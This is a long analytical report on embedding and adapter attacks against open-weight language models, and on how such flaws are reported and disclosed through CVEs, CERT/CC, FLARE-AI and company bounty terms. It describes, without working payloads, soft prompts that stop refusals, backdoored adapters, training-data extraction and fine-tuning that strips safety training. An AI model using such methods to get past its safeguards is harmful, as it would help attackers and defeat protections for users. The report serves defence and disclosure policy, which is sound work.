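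Signing can link the tested file to its publisher. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed. A provenance record describes where and how the file was built or published. Neither shows that an adapter is harmless, since an attacker can sign a backdoored file and accurately record its origin. They mainly protect against someone replacing a trusted publisher's file.

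The package index PyPI lists fingerprints for the files of vLLM 0.29.0, a widely used serving program, but no provenance record for any of them. Users can detect a damaged download by checking its fingerprint, but they can't detect a malicious file uploaded by an attacker who controls the publisher's account, because the page would show a matching fingerprint for that file too.

With these checks, customers can no longer use an adapter as soon as they upload it, and small publishers may not want to answer questions about their training data.

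#### Tuning by the provider

If the provider trains the adapter, the customer never submits a tensor or model file. This removes the risk from unsafe file formats and from adapters whose training history is hidden from the provider.

Customers can still do harm through the examples they upload. Hossain and colleagues' tests of the Booster defence showed that measured protection against this varies a great deal between models.

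The customer gives up control over the training method and has to trust the provider with the data, even if the training uses differential privacy. For a hospital or bank, that may be a greater concern than the attacks this policy prevents.

#### Output checks under every policy

Whatever kind of input a server accepts, it can search the model's replies for known access keys and private records, and use a classifier to flag harmful text.

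Exact searches miss paraphrases, and classifiers make mistakes, as Schwinn and Geisler found when they checked one by hand. An operator should therefore measure a filter's error rate on both attacks and ordinary conversations. Checking a complete reply also delays it, because the server can't show the first words while the model is still writing the rest.

Output checks do not protect against the vLLM flaws, which take effect before there is any output. An operator who needs embeddings has to install patches promptly and limit the server's access to what it needs.

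## Where a flaw can be reported, and on what terms

Security researchers have an established practice for reporting software flaws, called coordinated disclosure. It suits a fault in a model server such as vLLM, because the maintainers can release a corrected version. An embedding attack on an open-weight model is much harder to handle this way, because many companies may host the same weights and none may have a fix. Researchers have proposed ways to extend the practice to models, but as of late 2026 many companies still refuse reports of model flaws or accept them only under a confidentiality agreement.

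### How coordinated disclosure works

The finder of a flaw first reports it privately to whoever maintains the software. The two sides agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret while the maintainer prepares a fix. The maintainer then releases the fix with an advisory that names the affected versions, and the finder can publish the details. A 90-day deadline is the industry standard, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which sets out how the company reports flaws its models find in other people's software. The deadline keeps a slow or unwilling maintainer from hiding a flaw indefinitely.

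Many of these flaws receive a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to each one by the same name. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the catalogue and authorises other organisations to issue numbers for particular products. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that the catalogue covers weaknesses in software, hardware or services that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

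When a flaw affects several vendors, the finder can turn to a coordinator. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988. It takes the report, contacts the vendors, helps them agree on an embargo and publishes an advisory once they have fixes. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that when a coordinator is involved, no single vendor can suppress the finding permanently.

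### Why flaws in models fit badly

vLLM's maintainers could fix its sparse tensor flaw by adding the missing check, and operators could tell from the version number whether they had the fix. Neither is possible for an embedding attack on an open-weight model. The publisher can train a new version but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. A host can stop accepting embeddings, but that protects only its own service.

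The table compares four flaws from earlier sections. The last column is an interpretation of the CVE definition, since there are few precedents.

| Flaw | Who could act | What they could do | Fit with the CVE definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error in a server program | The program's maintainers | Release a corrected version | Clear |
| Refusals that fail under an embedding attack | The model's publisher and every host | Retrain the model or refuse embeddings | Doubtful, since no data leaks and the service keeps running |
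| Private tuning data that leaks through embeddings | The host that tuned the model | Refuse embeddings or retrain with more privacy | Plausible, since the leak harms confidentiality |
| Backdoor in a published adapter | The hub and everyone who installed the file | Delete the file | Plausible, since the attacker controls some of the output |

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues knew of only two CVEs for machine-learning systems. One concerned a Proofpoint email filter that returned such detailed scores that attackers could build a copy of it. The other concerned a language model exploit that let an attacker run code. When researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note, but the flaw did not get a CVE.

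It is also harder to show that a model has a flaw. Users expect a spam filter to miss some spam, so one missed message proves little. A useful report has to show how often the failure occurs or describe a reliable way to cause it. The vendor of a closed service may also change the model without telling anyone, leaving the reporter unable to reproduce the problem.

A downloaded model file doesn't change, so someone reporting an embedding attack on an open-weight model can name the exact file and send the vectors, and the recipient can repeat the test.

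An embargo can work for model behaviour when one company controls the model. Cattell and colleagues describe how Google researchers found that ChatGPT output private training data when asked to repeat a word forever. The researchers told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing. Someone who finds a similar attack on a popular open-weight model would have to inform dozens of hosts, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

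### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues proposed a process for models called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, so what counts as a flaw depends on what the vendor has promised. The process works as follows:

1. The vendor publishes a model card, a document that describes the whole system. The card states what the system should do, with measurable targets where possible, and lists known problems that the vendor does not expect to fix within a year.
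2. The reporter submits examples of inputs and outputs and explains how they conflict with the card.
3. The vendor checks whether the examples support the claim and whether the behaviour really conflicts with the card. It can ask for more data if the examples are too few or unrepresentative.
4. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the vendor won't show the reporter.
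5. Software reruns the examples from time to time, because a later version of the model may bring back a flaw that the vendor had fixed.

Suppose a host accepts embeddings and promises in its model card that its model refuses to write malware. An embedding attack that stops those refusals would be reportable as a flaw, but the same attack on a base model released without safety training would not.

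The weak point is that vendors write their own model cards, so a host could list all embedding attacks as a known problem and leave the panel little ground to object. The host's customers would at least learn of the risk. Cattell and colleagues also acknowledge that model cards have no common standard and that many vendors don't publish them.

### A standard report and a coordination centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper, gives more attention to getting reports to everyone they concern. Flaws often transfer between similar models, but researchers may tell only one developer. According to Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the 2025 paper proposes a standard report, protection and rewards for researchers, and a central body to pass reports on.

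The standard report identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies the behaviour violates. For flaws in a model's output, it should include statistics on how often the bad output appears. For an embedding attack, these would have to include the number of attempts per request, which made a large difference to the results in tests of circuit breakers.

The central body, a Disclosure Coordination Center, would send each report to the developers, model hubs, hosting services, app makers and government agencies concerned. This would suit soft prompts and adapters better than a report to the developer alone, since hubs distribute the adapters and hosting services decide whether to accept embeddings. The center would also set the publication date for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

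The paper also recommends that companies pay for reports of safety problems as well as security flaws. Many companies offer only an email address, which Longpre and Appel consider inadequate because it doesn't let a researcher report anonymously and stay in contact while the company works on the flaw.

### FLARE-AI

Some of the same researchers then built a reporting tool, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while MITRE's form for attacks on AI had 53. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

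A reporter who uses FLARE-AI first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter fills in at least six fields and can add up to about 30. The tool turns the answers into a report that other software can read and suggests recipients based on the affected system. The reporter can send it to them or download it and handle the rest alone.

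CERT/CC helped develop FLARE-AI, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as feeding reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. But at its release on 1 July 2026, the tool was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

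Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's model. FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw, so someone could report a backdoored adapter today. Finding everyone who has merged that adapter into a model is harder, and the tool can't yet do this.

### What companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports that 96 of the 264 AI vendors it examined (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 (18%) had disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws. Of those policies, 90% covered model extraction, 71% covered prompt injection, and 27% covered jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training.

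Data access was among the problems that vendors accepted most consistently, so they are more likely to consider a report that a soft prompt can obtain private data than a report that it can stop a model's refusals.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic publishes several sets of terms. Its public bug bounty pays for reports of flaws in its infrastructure and code, but excludes jailbreaks and harmful output, which it asks people to report by email instead. The terms, dated 7 May 2026, also exclude denial-of-service attacks from rewards, so a request that only crashes a server might earn nothing. Researchers may not publish until Anthropic confirms in writing, but they can report similar flaws to other companies.

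Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also excludes adversarial testing of models and gives a different email address for jailbreaks. Anthropic asks researchers who find a flaw that affects several companies to report it to each one separately. FLARE-AI is meant to remove this duplicated work.

A separate programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests. It covers only biological threats, and researchers must apply to join. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. Unlike an embargo, this restriction has no end date.

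Anthropic's channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is much more open. It covers Claude Fable 5, a model released in 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and tell other affected companies. The channel doesn't pay for findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to government pressure over Fable 5, but Anthropic may also see less danger in publishing a cyber jailbreak than a biological one.

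#### Other developers

Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, so neither is a neutral observer. Their account is still useful because they have used the channels they describe.

According to them, OpenAI also runs a bounty for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons, and its NDA covers all prompts, outputs and findings. They found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. The survey by Longpre and colleagues found a narrower exclusion at Google, whose programme accepts three of four categories of prompt attack and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere.

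SpaceXAI asks people to report problems with its models by email. Barton-Cooper emailed evidence in October 2025 that a jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. This single case doesn't show how the company treats reports in general.

Google says it keeps jailbreaks out of its programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers people to use the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method of attack rather than a single bad reply.

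Google's reason applies more strongly to embedding attacks than to ordinary jailbreaks. A filter trained on examples of hostile text can't process a soft prompt, and defences trained into models have often failed against better attacks. A flaw that takes years to fix justifies a longer deadline and a temporary measure, such as switching off embeddings, but it doesn't justify refusing the report.

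| Channel | Reports of model behaviour | Terms for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bug bounty | Excluded, sent to an email address | After written confirmation |
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted from selected applicants | NDA that also covers fixed flaws |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Accepted from anyone | After agreement on timing |
| OpenAI, weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted from selected applicants | NDA on all findings |
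| Google, vulnerability programme | Some prompt attacks accepted | Allows public disclosure |
| SpaceXAI, bug bounty | Excluded, sent to an email address | Not reported |

NDAs help keep attackers from using a jailbreak before the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers immediately.

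#### Embeddings, adapters and fine-tuning

None of Anthropic's published terms for these channels mentions embeddings, adapters or fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, because its models are closed and outsiders can't attack them directly with soft prompts. Companies that host open-weight models or accept uploaded adapters have the most reason to name these flaws in their terms. A host could remove much of the uncertainty by adding one sentence to its policy that says whether it wants reports of hostile embeddings and adapters and who will read them.

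### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

A recipient with many reports must decide which to handle first. The usual severity scale for CVEs measures harm to software, and companies have graded jailbreaks by their own rules, which are often secret. In 2026, after a reported jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Fable 5, Anthropic began work on a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners (Quartz, 2026).

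The dispute showed why a scale would help. Anthropic tested the reported technique and concluded that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they did not already have. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government had no agreed scale against which to check that judgement.

In its draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four questions:

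- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find it?

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, because no fix is likely soon, which would often be true of an embedding attack.

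If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

An embedding attack on a small open-weight model would probably score zero too, even if it stopped every refusal, because the model contains no information that an attacker can't get elsewhere. The same attack on a much more capable model could score highly. The score therefore depends on both the attack and the model, so a coordinator would need a separate score for each affected model.

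The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it cannot be used to grade the leak of a hospital's tuning data or an adapter that makes a model smear a politician.

### Legal protection and reporting duties

Researchers who test a company's model may break its terms of service, which can prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith. Anthropic makes this promise in its bug bounty and its disclosure policy, but who qualifies is at its "sole determination". Both exclude jailbreaks from their main scope, so it is unclear whether the promise covers someone who reports a jailbreak by email.

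Longpre and Appel propose a stronger version, in which a company would not take legal action against a researcher without evidence that they broke its published rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) says the proposal would also protect researchers from having their accounts closed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a US free-speech organisation, supports the proposal. Johnson, its policy director, writes that independent evaluation of AI lacks legal protection.

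A company's promise binds only that company, so a prosecutor or another customer could still take action against a researcher. This matters on a shared server, where a malformed tensor could interrupt other people's work. A researcher can avoid most of this risk by testing a private copy of the model and server, which is possible with vLLM and any open-weight model, though the model's licence still applies.

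Several laws require organisations to accept reports of security flaws. US civilian agencies and many federal contractors must have disclosure policies, according to Cattell and colleagues. In the EU, the NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to have a coordinated disclosure process. The Cyber Resilience Act, which takes effect in stages, requires the same of software manufacturers. These laws concern security vulnerabilities, so a company could probably comply and still reject a report that its model fails to refuse requests it should.

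Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers are therefore unlikely to file many reports under Article 73 before those dates.

Incident reporting would miss most of the flaws described here. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation, whereas a flaw may not have harmed anyone yet. An embedding attack that has worked only in a laboratory would probably not meet the AI Act's own definition of an incident either.

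## How much of an attack to publish

Researchers who develop an embedding attack should usually publish the method and the results but keep the trained vectors private. The vectors are a finished attack that someone can use without understanding it, and defenders learn very little from them. Delaying publication helps only if someone can use the time to block the attack. A company that hosts a model can do this, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

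### Attacks published without a warning

Ozdayi and colleagues released the code for their extraction attack. They acknowledged that someone with a model's weights could misuse it to extract private information, but wanted developers to know about the danger and adopt defences.

Schwinn and colleagues also linked to their code but expected less from defences. They note in their impact statement that researchers had tried for a decade to make machine-learning models robust against attacks without solving the problem. They therefore see awareness as a key strategy and hope it will discourage irresponsible use of language models in critical sectors. They also suggest that developers test models with embedding attacks before deployment.

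Chen and colleagues warn that a user with a model's weights and enough computing power can make it output any text. In their experiments the user had to know the text already, but they think knowing part of it may be enough. That would matter if someone roughly remembered information that a developer had deleted. They built their attack with LLMart, a software library that three of them had helped write, so others could repeat the attack without writing new code.

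None of these three statements mentions warning anyone before publication. The researchers attacked downloaded models on their own machines, and a warning would not have let the models' publishers fix copies already downloaded. But a warning could still have helped any host that accepted embeddings.

### Three studies that warned providers first

Researchers who attacked live services were more cautious. The table shows whom they told and what followed.

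| Study | Target | Whom the researchers told | Wait before publication | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | ChatGPT | OpenAI, and the developers of the other models in the study | 90 days | None named in the disclosure statement |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI and Google models | OpenAI, Google and other services that might be vulnerable | Until defences were in place | Both companies changed their interfaces |
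| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | No dates given | Changes expected but not confirmed |

The ChatGPT case is the clearest example of a fixed deadline. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for about $200. They discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023 and told OpenAI on 30 August, so the 90-day deadline fell on 28 November. Several other people independently found the same trick in early August, but did not realise that the output was training data. Other people may therefore find an attack during the three months it is kept secret.

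In the second case, the researchers waited for a fix, rather than a set date, before publishing. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked out the final layer of weights in two OpenAI models from the models' answers for less than $20. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights, checked the results with the company and deleted the data. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

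The researchers also withheld some results. They published the size of the internal vectors for three older models that OpenAI had since retired, but left it out for GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request. They never ran the full attack on that model, to keep its weights secure. One of the researchers worked at OpenAI and several worked at Google DeepMind, so other teams may find it harder to get this much cooperation.

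Before publishing *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues told OpenAI that ten training examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. They planned to release their code without all the data needed for the attack. They argued that the code would give attackers little new, since ordinary fine-tuning can already weaken a model's safety training. They also withheld their harmful test requests and the model's replies, partly because some replies contained what looked like real links to malicious websites. To let others check the work, they also reported results on a public set of harmful requests that were less practical for an attacker.

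In each of these cases, a few companies controlled the affected models. By contrast, *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that affects the many companies that build products on language models. The attack reveals the settings a service uses to choose each word. The researchers contacted none of the companies because there were too many, but they tested only their own systems and included a possible defence in the paper. Their reason is understandable, but they could still have warned the largest companies or asked a coordinator to pass the report on.

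### When publication helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publishing research will prevent more misuse than it causes. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, whose largest versions OpenAI had at first withheld for fear of misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed arguments from software security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these applied to AI.

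Publishing an attack helps attackers if they can use what they read and would not have found the attack anyway. It most helps those with enough skill to use the attack but not to discover it. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Software flaws are well suited to disclosure because a maintainer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems, which meant changing locks building by building. Open-weight models resemble the locks because people around the world hold copies, and each owner has to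 act separately.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They count only the effects on security, so the general benefits of open science could still justify publishing. They were also thinking mainly of AI systems that imitate people, such as a cloned voice on the telephone, which exploit ordinary social habits. Embedding attacks on a hosted model are easier to stop than these social attacks, because the host can refuse to accept vectors as input, but embedding attacks on a downloaded model are about as hard to stop.

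Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, sometimes made by researchers, that publication is justified because another team would soon publish the same result. They ask researchers to consider what they would want the whole field to do. They accept, however, that publication matters less if attackers would discover the method themselves. Carlini and colleagues make this argument, and point out that another research team found the same flaw at about the same time. This shows that experts could easily find the flaw, but it is weaker evidence that criminals could.

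Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend comparing forms of release, from basic insights to code, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. The table makes this comparison for embedding attacks.

| Material | Value to an attacker | Value to a defender |
|---|---|---|
| The finding and its success rate | Small, because the basic attack is already public | Tells hosts why they should restrict embeddings |
| Training code | Saves work for someone who has the weights | Lets developers test their own models and defences |
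| A trained soft prompt | A finished attack on any host that runs the same weights and accepts vectors | A quick test for one known attack |
| Harmful replies or extracted records | Possibly usable as they are | Lets others check the claimed success rate |

The trained soft prompt has the worst balance of benefit to risk, because defenders can't read its vectors and attackers can easily replace them. Publishing extracted records would harm the people they describe.

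### Four positions

The case for publishing everything draws on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows exactly how it works, as long as the key is secret. Schwinn and colleagues apply the principle to unlearning, arguing that a model should not reveal deleted information however many times someone asks. Openness also helps researchers correct each other. Schwinn and Geisler broke the circuit-breaker defence because they could test the same models. Nobody can recall released weights, so keeping the attack secret for longer won't repair them.

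Kerckhoffs's principle is advice to designers about what to assume, and it does not require researchers to publish finished attacks. It also depends on the owner being able to replace a leaked key. An open-weight model has nothing comparable to replace, so a published soft prompt would keep working on any exact copy to which someone could submit vectors.

Others would notify first and then publish. The best argument for this is that it has worked: OpenAI and Google had defences in place before Carlini and colleagues described their attack. With an embedding attack, a delay gives hosts time to restrict embeddings and software maintainers time to fix their programs. It helps the model's publisher much less, and a long embargo until the next version would leave users of the current one uninformed.

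Researchers who notify hosts before publishing must also decide what to release when the delay ends. If a host ignored the warning, a trained soft prompt is as dangerous to it after a 90-day delay as it was before.

A third position is to publish the findings without working code or trained vectors. Operators then learn how serious the attack is and how to respond, while people who could only use a finished tool have nothing to copy. However, other researchers can't easily check the results. This is a serious drawback for embedding attacks, where measured success has depended heavily on details such as the number of attempts per request.

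Researchers should decide separately whether to publish an attack's code and its trained vectors. Withholding the code offers limited protection, because an embedding attack is ordinary prompt tuning with a different target, and libraries such as LLMart already exist. Withholding the vectors barely hinders other researchers, who can use the code to train their own. A skilled attacker can do the same, but withholding the vectors does stop someone who has neither the skill nor the hardware to train a soft prompt and could only send a published one to a host.

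The argument for withholding an attack altogether is strongest when the possible harm is great and no defence exists. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment research in the 1960s, which would have helped states build bombs but not shelters. Publishing a new attack on a very capable open-weight model could similarly help attackers more than defenders, because nobody can repair the released copies.

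Even then, complete secrecy leaves hosts unaware that they need to restrict embeddings. A researcher can reduce this problem by warning them privately. Secrecy also fails once someone else finds the attack, as the ChatGPT case shows. Researchers can still keep a new technique or a particular soft prompt secret, but it is too late to hide the general idea of an embedding attack.

### What conferences require

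Some conference rules push researchers towards releasing more. USENIX requires every final paper for its 2026 security symposium, one of the field's main conferences, to include an appendix on ethics and another on open science. The ethics appendix must analyse the effects on everyone with a stake in the work, or justify a different approach.

USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share research artefacts, including datasets, scripts, programs and source code. Under the 2026 rules, USENIX rejects even accepted papers if the authors withhold artefacts without a satisfactory reason. A committee checks that everything the authors promised is publicly and permanently available.

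A trained soft prompt could count as an artefact, so authors who want to withhold one should explain why in the open science appendix. A good reason is that the file is a ready-to-use attack and the code is enough to test the paper's claims. Authors who are unsure should follow the advice in the rules and ask the conference's chairs before submitting. They should not promise to release vectors they might later want to remove.

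IEEE S&P, another leading security conference, strongly encouraged authors to submit artefacts in 2026 but made their evaluation optional. For 2027, USENIX still requires the open science appendix, where authors discuss what they share, but only recommends the ethics appendix, where they discuss who could be harmed by it.

Machine-learning papers can deal with these questions much more briefly. Carlini and colleagues presented their work in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Their two-paragraph impact statement covers both the warnings to providers and the reasons for publishing. Schwinn and colleagues' statement is one paragraph long and does not discuss whether to release the code.

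### Whether AI tools make embargoes pointless

An embargo is useful only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw before it ends, and AI tools may be making such flaws easier to find. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source software, wrote on a security mailing list that his projects were receiving a flood of reports from researchers who had used language models to look for flaws. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find the same flaws, and to stop keeping the reports secret. He also worried that AI companies train on their users' conversations, so a confidential flaw typed into a chatbot might later reach other users.

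Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that the answer depends on how hard the flaw was to find. Many people could repeat a discovery made by a small model on a desktop computer, but far fewer could repeat one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computation. He was less worried about leaks through training, because the mailing list allows embargoes of at most 14 days and training a new model takes much longer.

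Dahlman's main argument for keeping embargoes is that AI tools speed up reporting flaws more than fixing them. If every report became public immediately, maintainers would have to keep dropping their current work for the latest one, and would fix fewer flaws overall.

Neither of them gives data on how quickly people rediscover or exploit flaws. Their exchange is about secrecy before publication, and faster exploitation after publication is a separate risk. A coding tool could help an unskilled attacker turn a paper's description into a working program. Withholding code would then protect even less than it does now. Operators would also have less time to respond once a paper appeared, which is a reason to warn hosts early. The attacker would still need hardware and a copy of the weights to train a soft prompt, so faster exploitation does not weaken the case for withholding vectors.

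### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains a soft prompt that stops a popular open-weight model from refusing harmful requests. One company hosts a fine-tuned copy of the model and accepts embeddings from customers. While testing the attack on her own server, the researcher notices that the serving library the company uses accepts embeddings in one type of request even when the operator has switched them off, so hosts that believe they accept only text are exposed too.

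Because of the flaw in the library, the researcher should publish the attack only after the maintainers release a fix. Until then, switching embeddings off, the usual advice to hosts, doesn't fully work. Publishing earlier would tell attackers about a weakness that many hosts could not yet fix.

She reports to all three parties on the first day but tells each of them something different:

| Party | What she sends on day 0 | How long she waits | What she releases |
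|---|---|---|---|
| Library maintainers | The affected versions and a test request with random vectors | Until a fix is ready, up to 90 days | An advisory with the fix, and the test request 30 days later |
| The host | The soft prompt, its success rate and advice to block embeddings before they reach the library | Until the library's users have had 30 days to upgrade | Nothing that identifies the host without its consent |
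| The model's publisher | The soft prompt, the training code and the test results | The same date as for the host | The method, results and code, but not the vectors |

The maintainers don't need the soft prompt, because random vectors are enough to show that the library accepts input it should refuse. The host needs the soft prompt to check whether the attack still works on its fine-tuned copy, since the researcher has tested only her own copy and should not attack the company's service without permission. She can advise the host to block embeddings earlier in its system without describing the library flaw, so that fewer people know about it.

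Suppose the maintainers release their fix on day 40. Operators learn from the advisory which versions are affected and that they should upgrade, and a coordinator passes the warning on to other hosts. Attackers can now study the fix to learn about the flaw, but they don't yet have a description of the soft prompt attack. The researcher gives operators 30 days to upgrade and publishes her paper on day 70. The 90-day limit follows common practice, while the 30 days are a judgement about how long upgrades take.

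The paper explains how the researcher trained the vectors, how many attempts she made per request, and how well the model resisted the same requests without the soft prompt. The public code trains vectors to produce a harmless sentence, and other researchers can use it to check the method. This is only a small obstacle to misuse, because an expert could easily change the target. She gives the original soft prompt privately to researchers who need it to test a defence.

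She doesn't wait for the publisher to train a new model, because that could take many months and the old copies would still be vulnerable afterwards. The publisher can use the 70 days to prepare a warning for the model's users and start work on a more resistant version.

If there is still no fix on day 90, she publishes a warning to operators with instructions for blocking embeddings before they reach the library, but leaves out the test request. If she learns that attackers are already using the flaw, she publishes the warning immediately, because secrecy would then mainly keep the victims uninformed.

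The plan would also change if the attack could do more harm. If the soft prompt extracted private records from her test copy, she would delete them after confirming the result and publish only their number. If it made a highly capable model give detailed help with biological weapons, she would have reason to withhold the training code as well, at least where it contained a new technique. She would still warn the hosts, since they can refuse the vectors.
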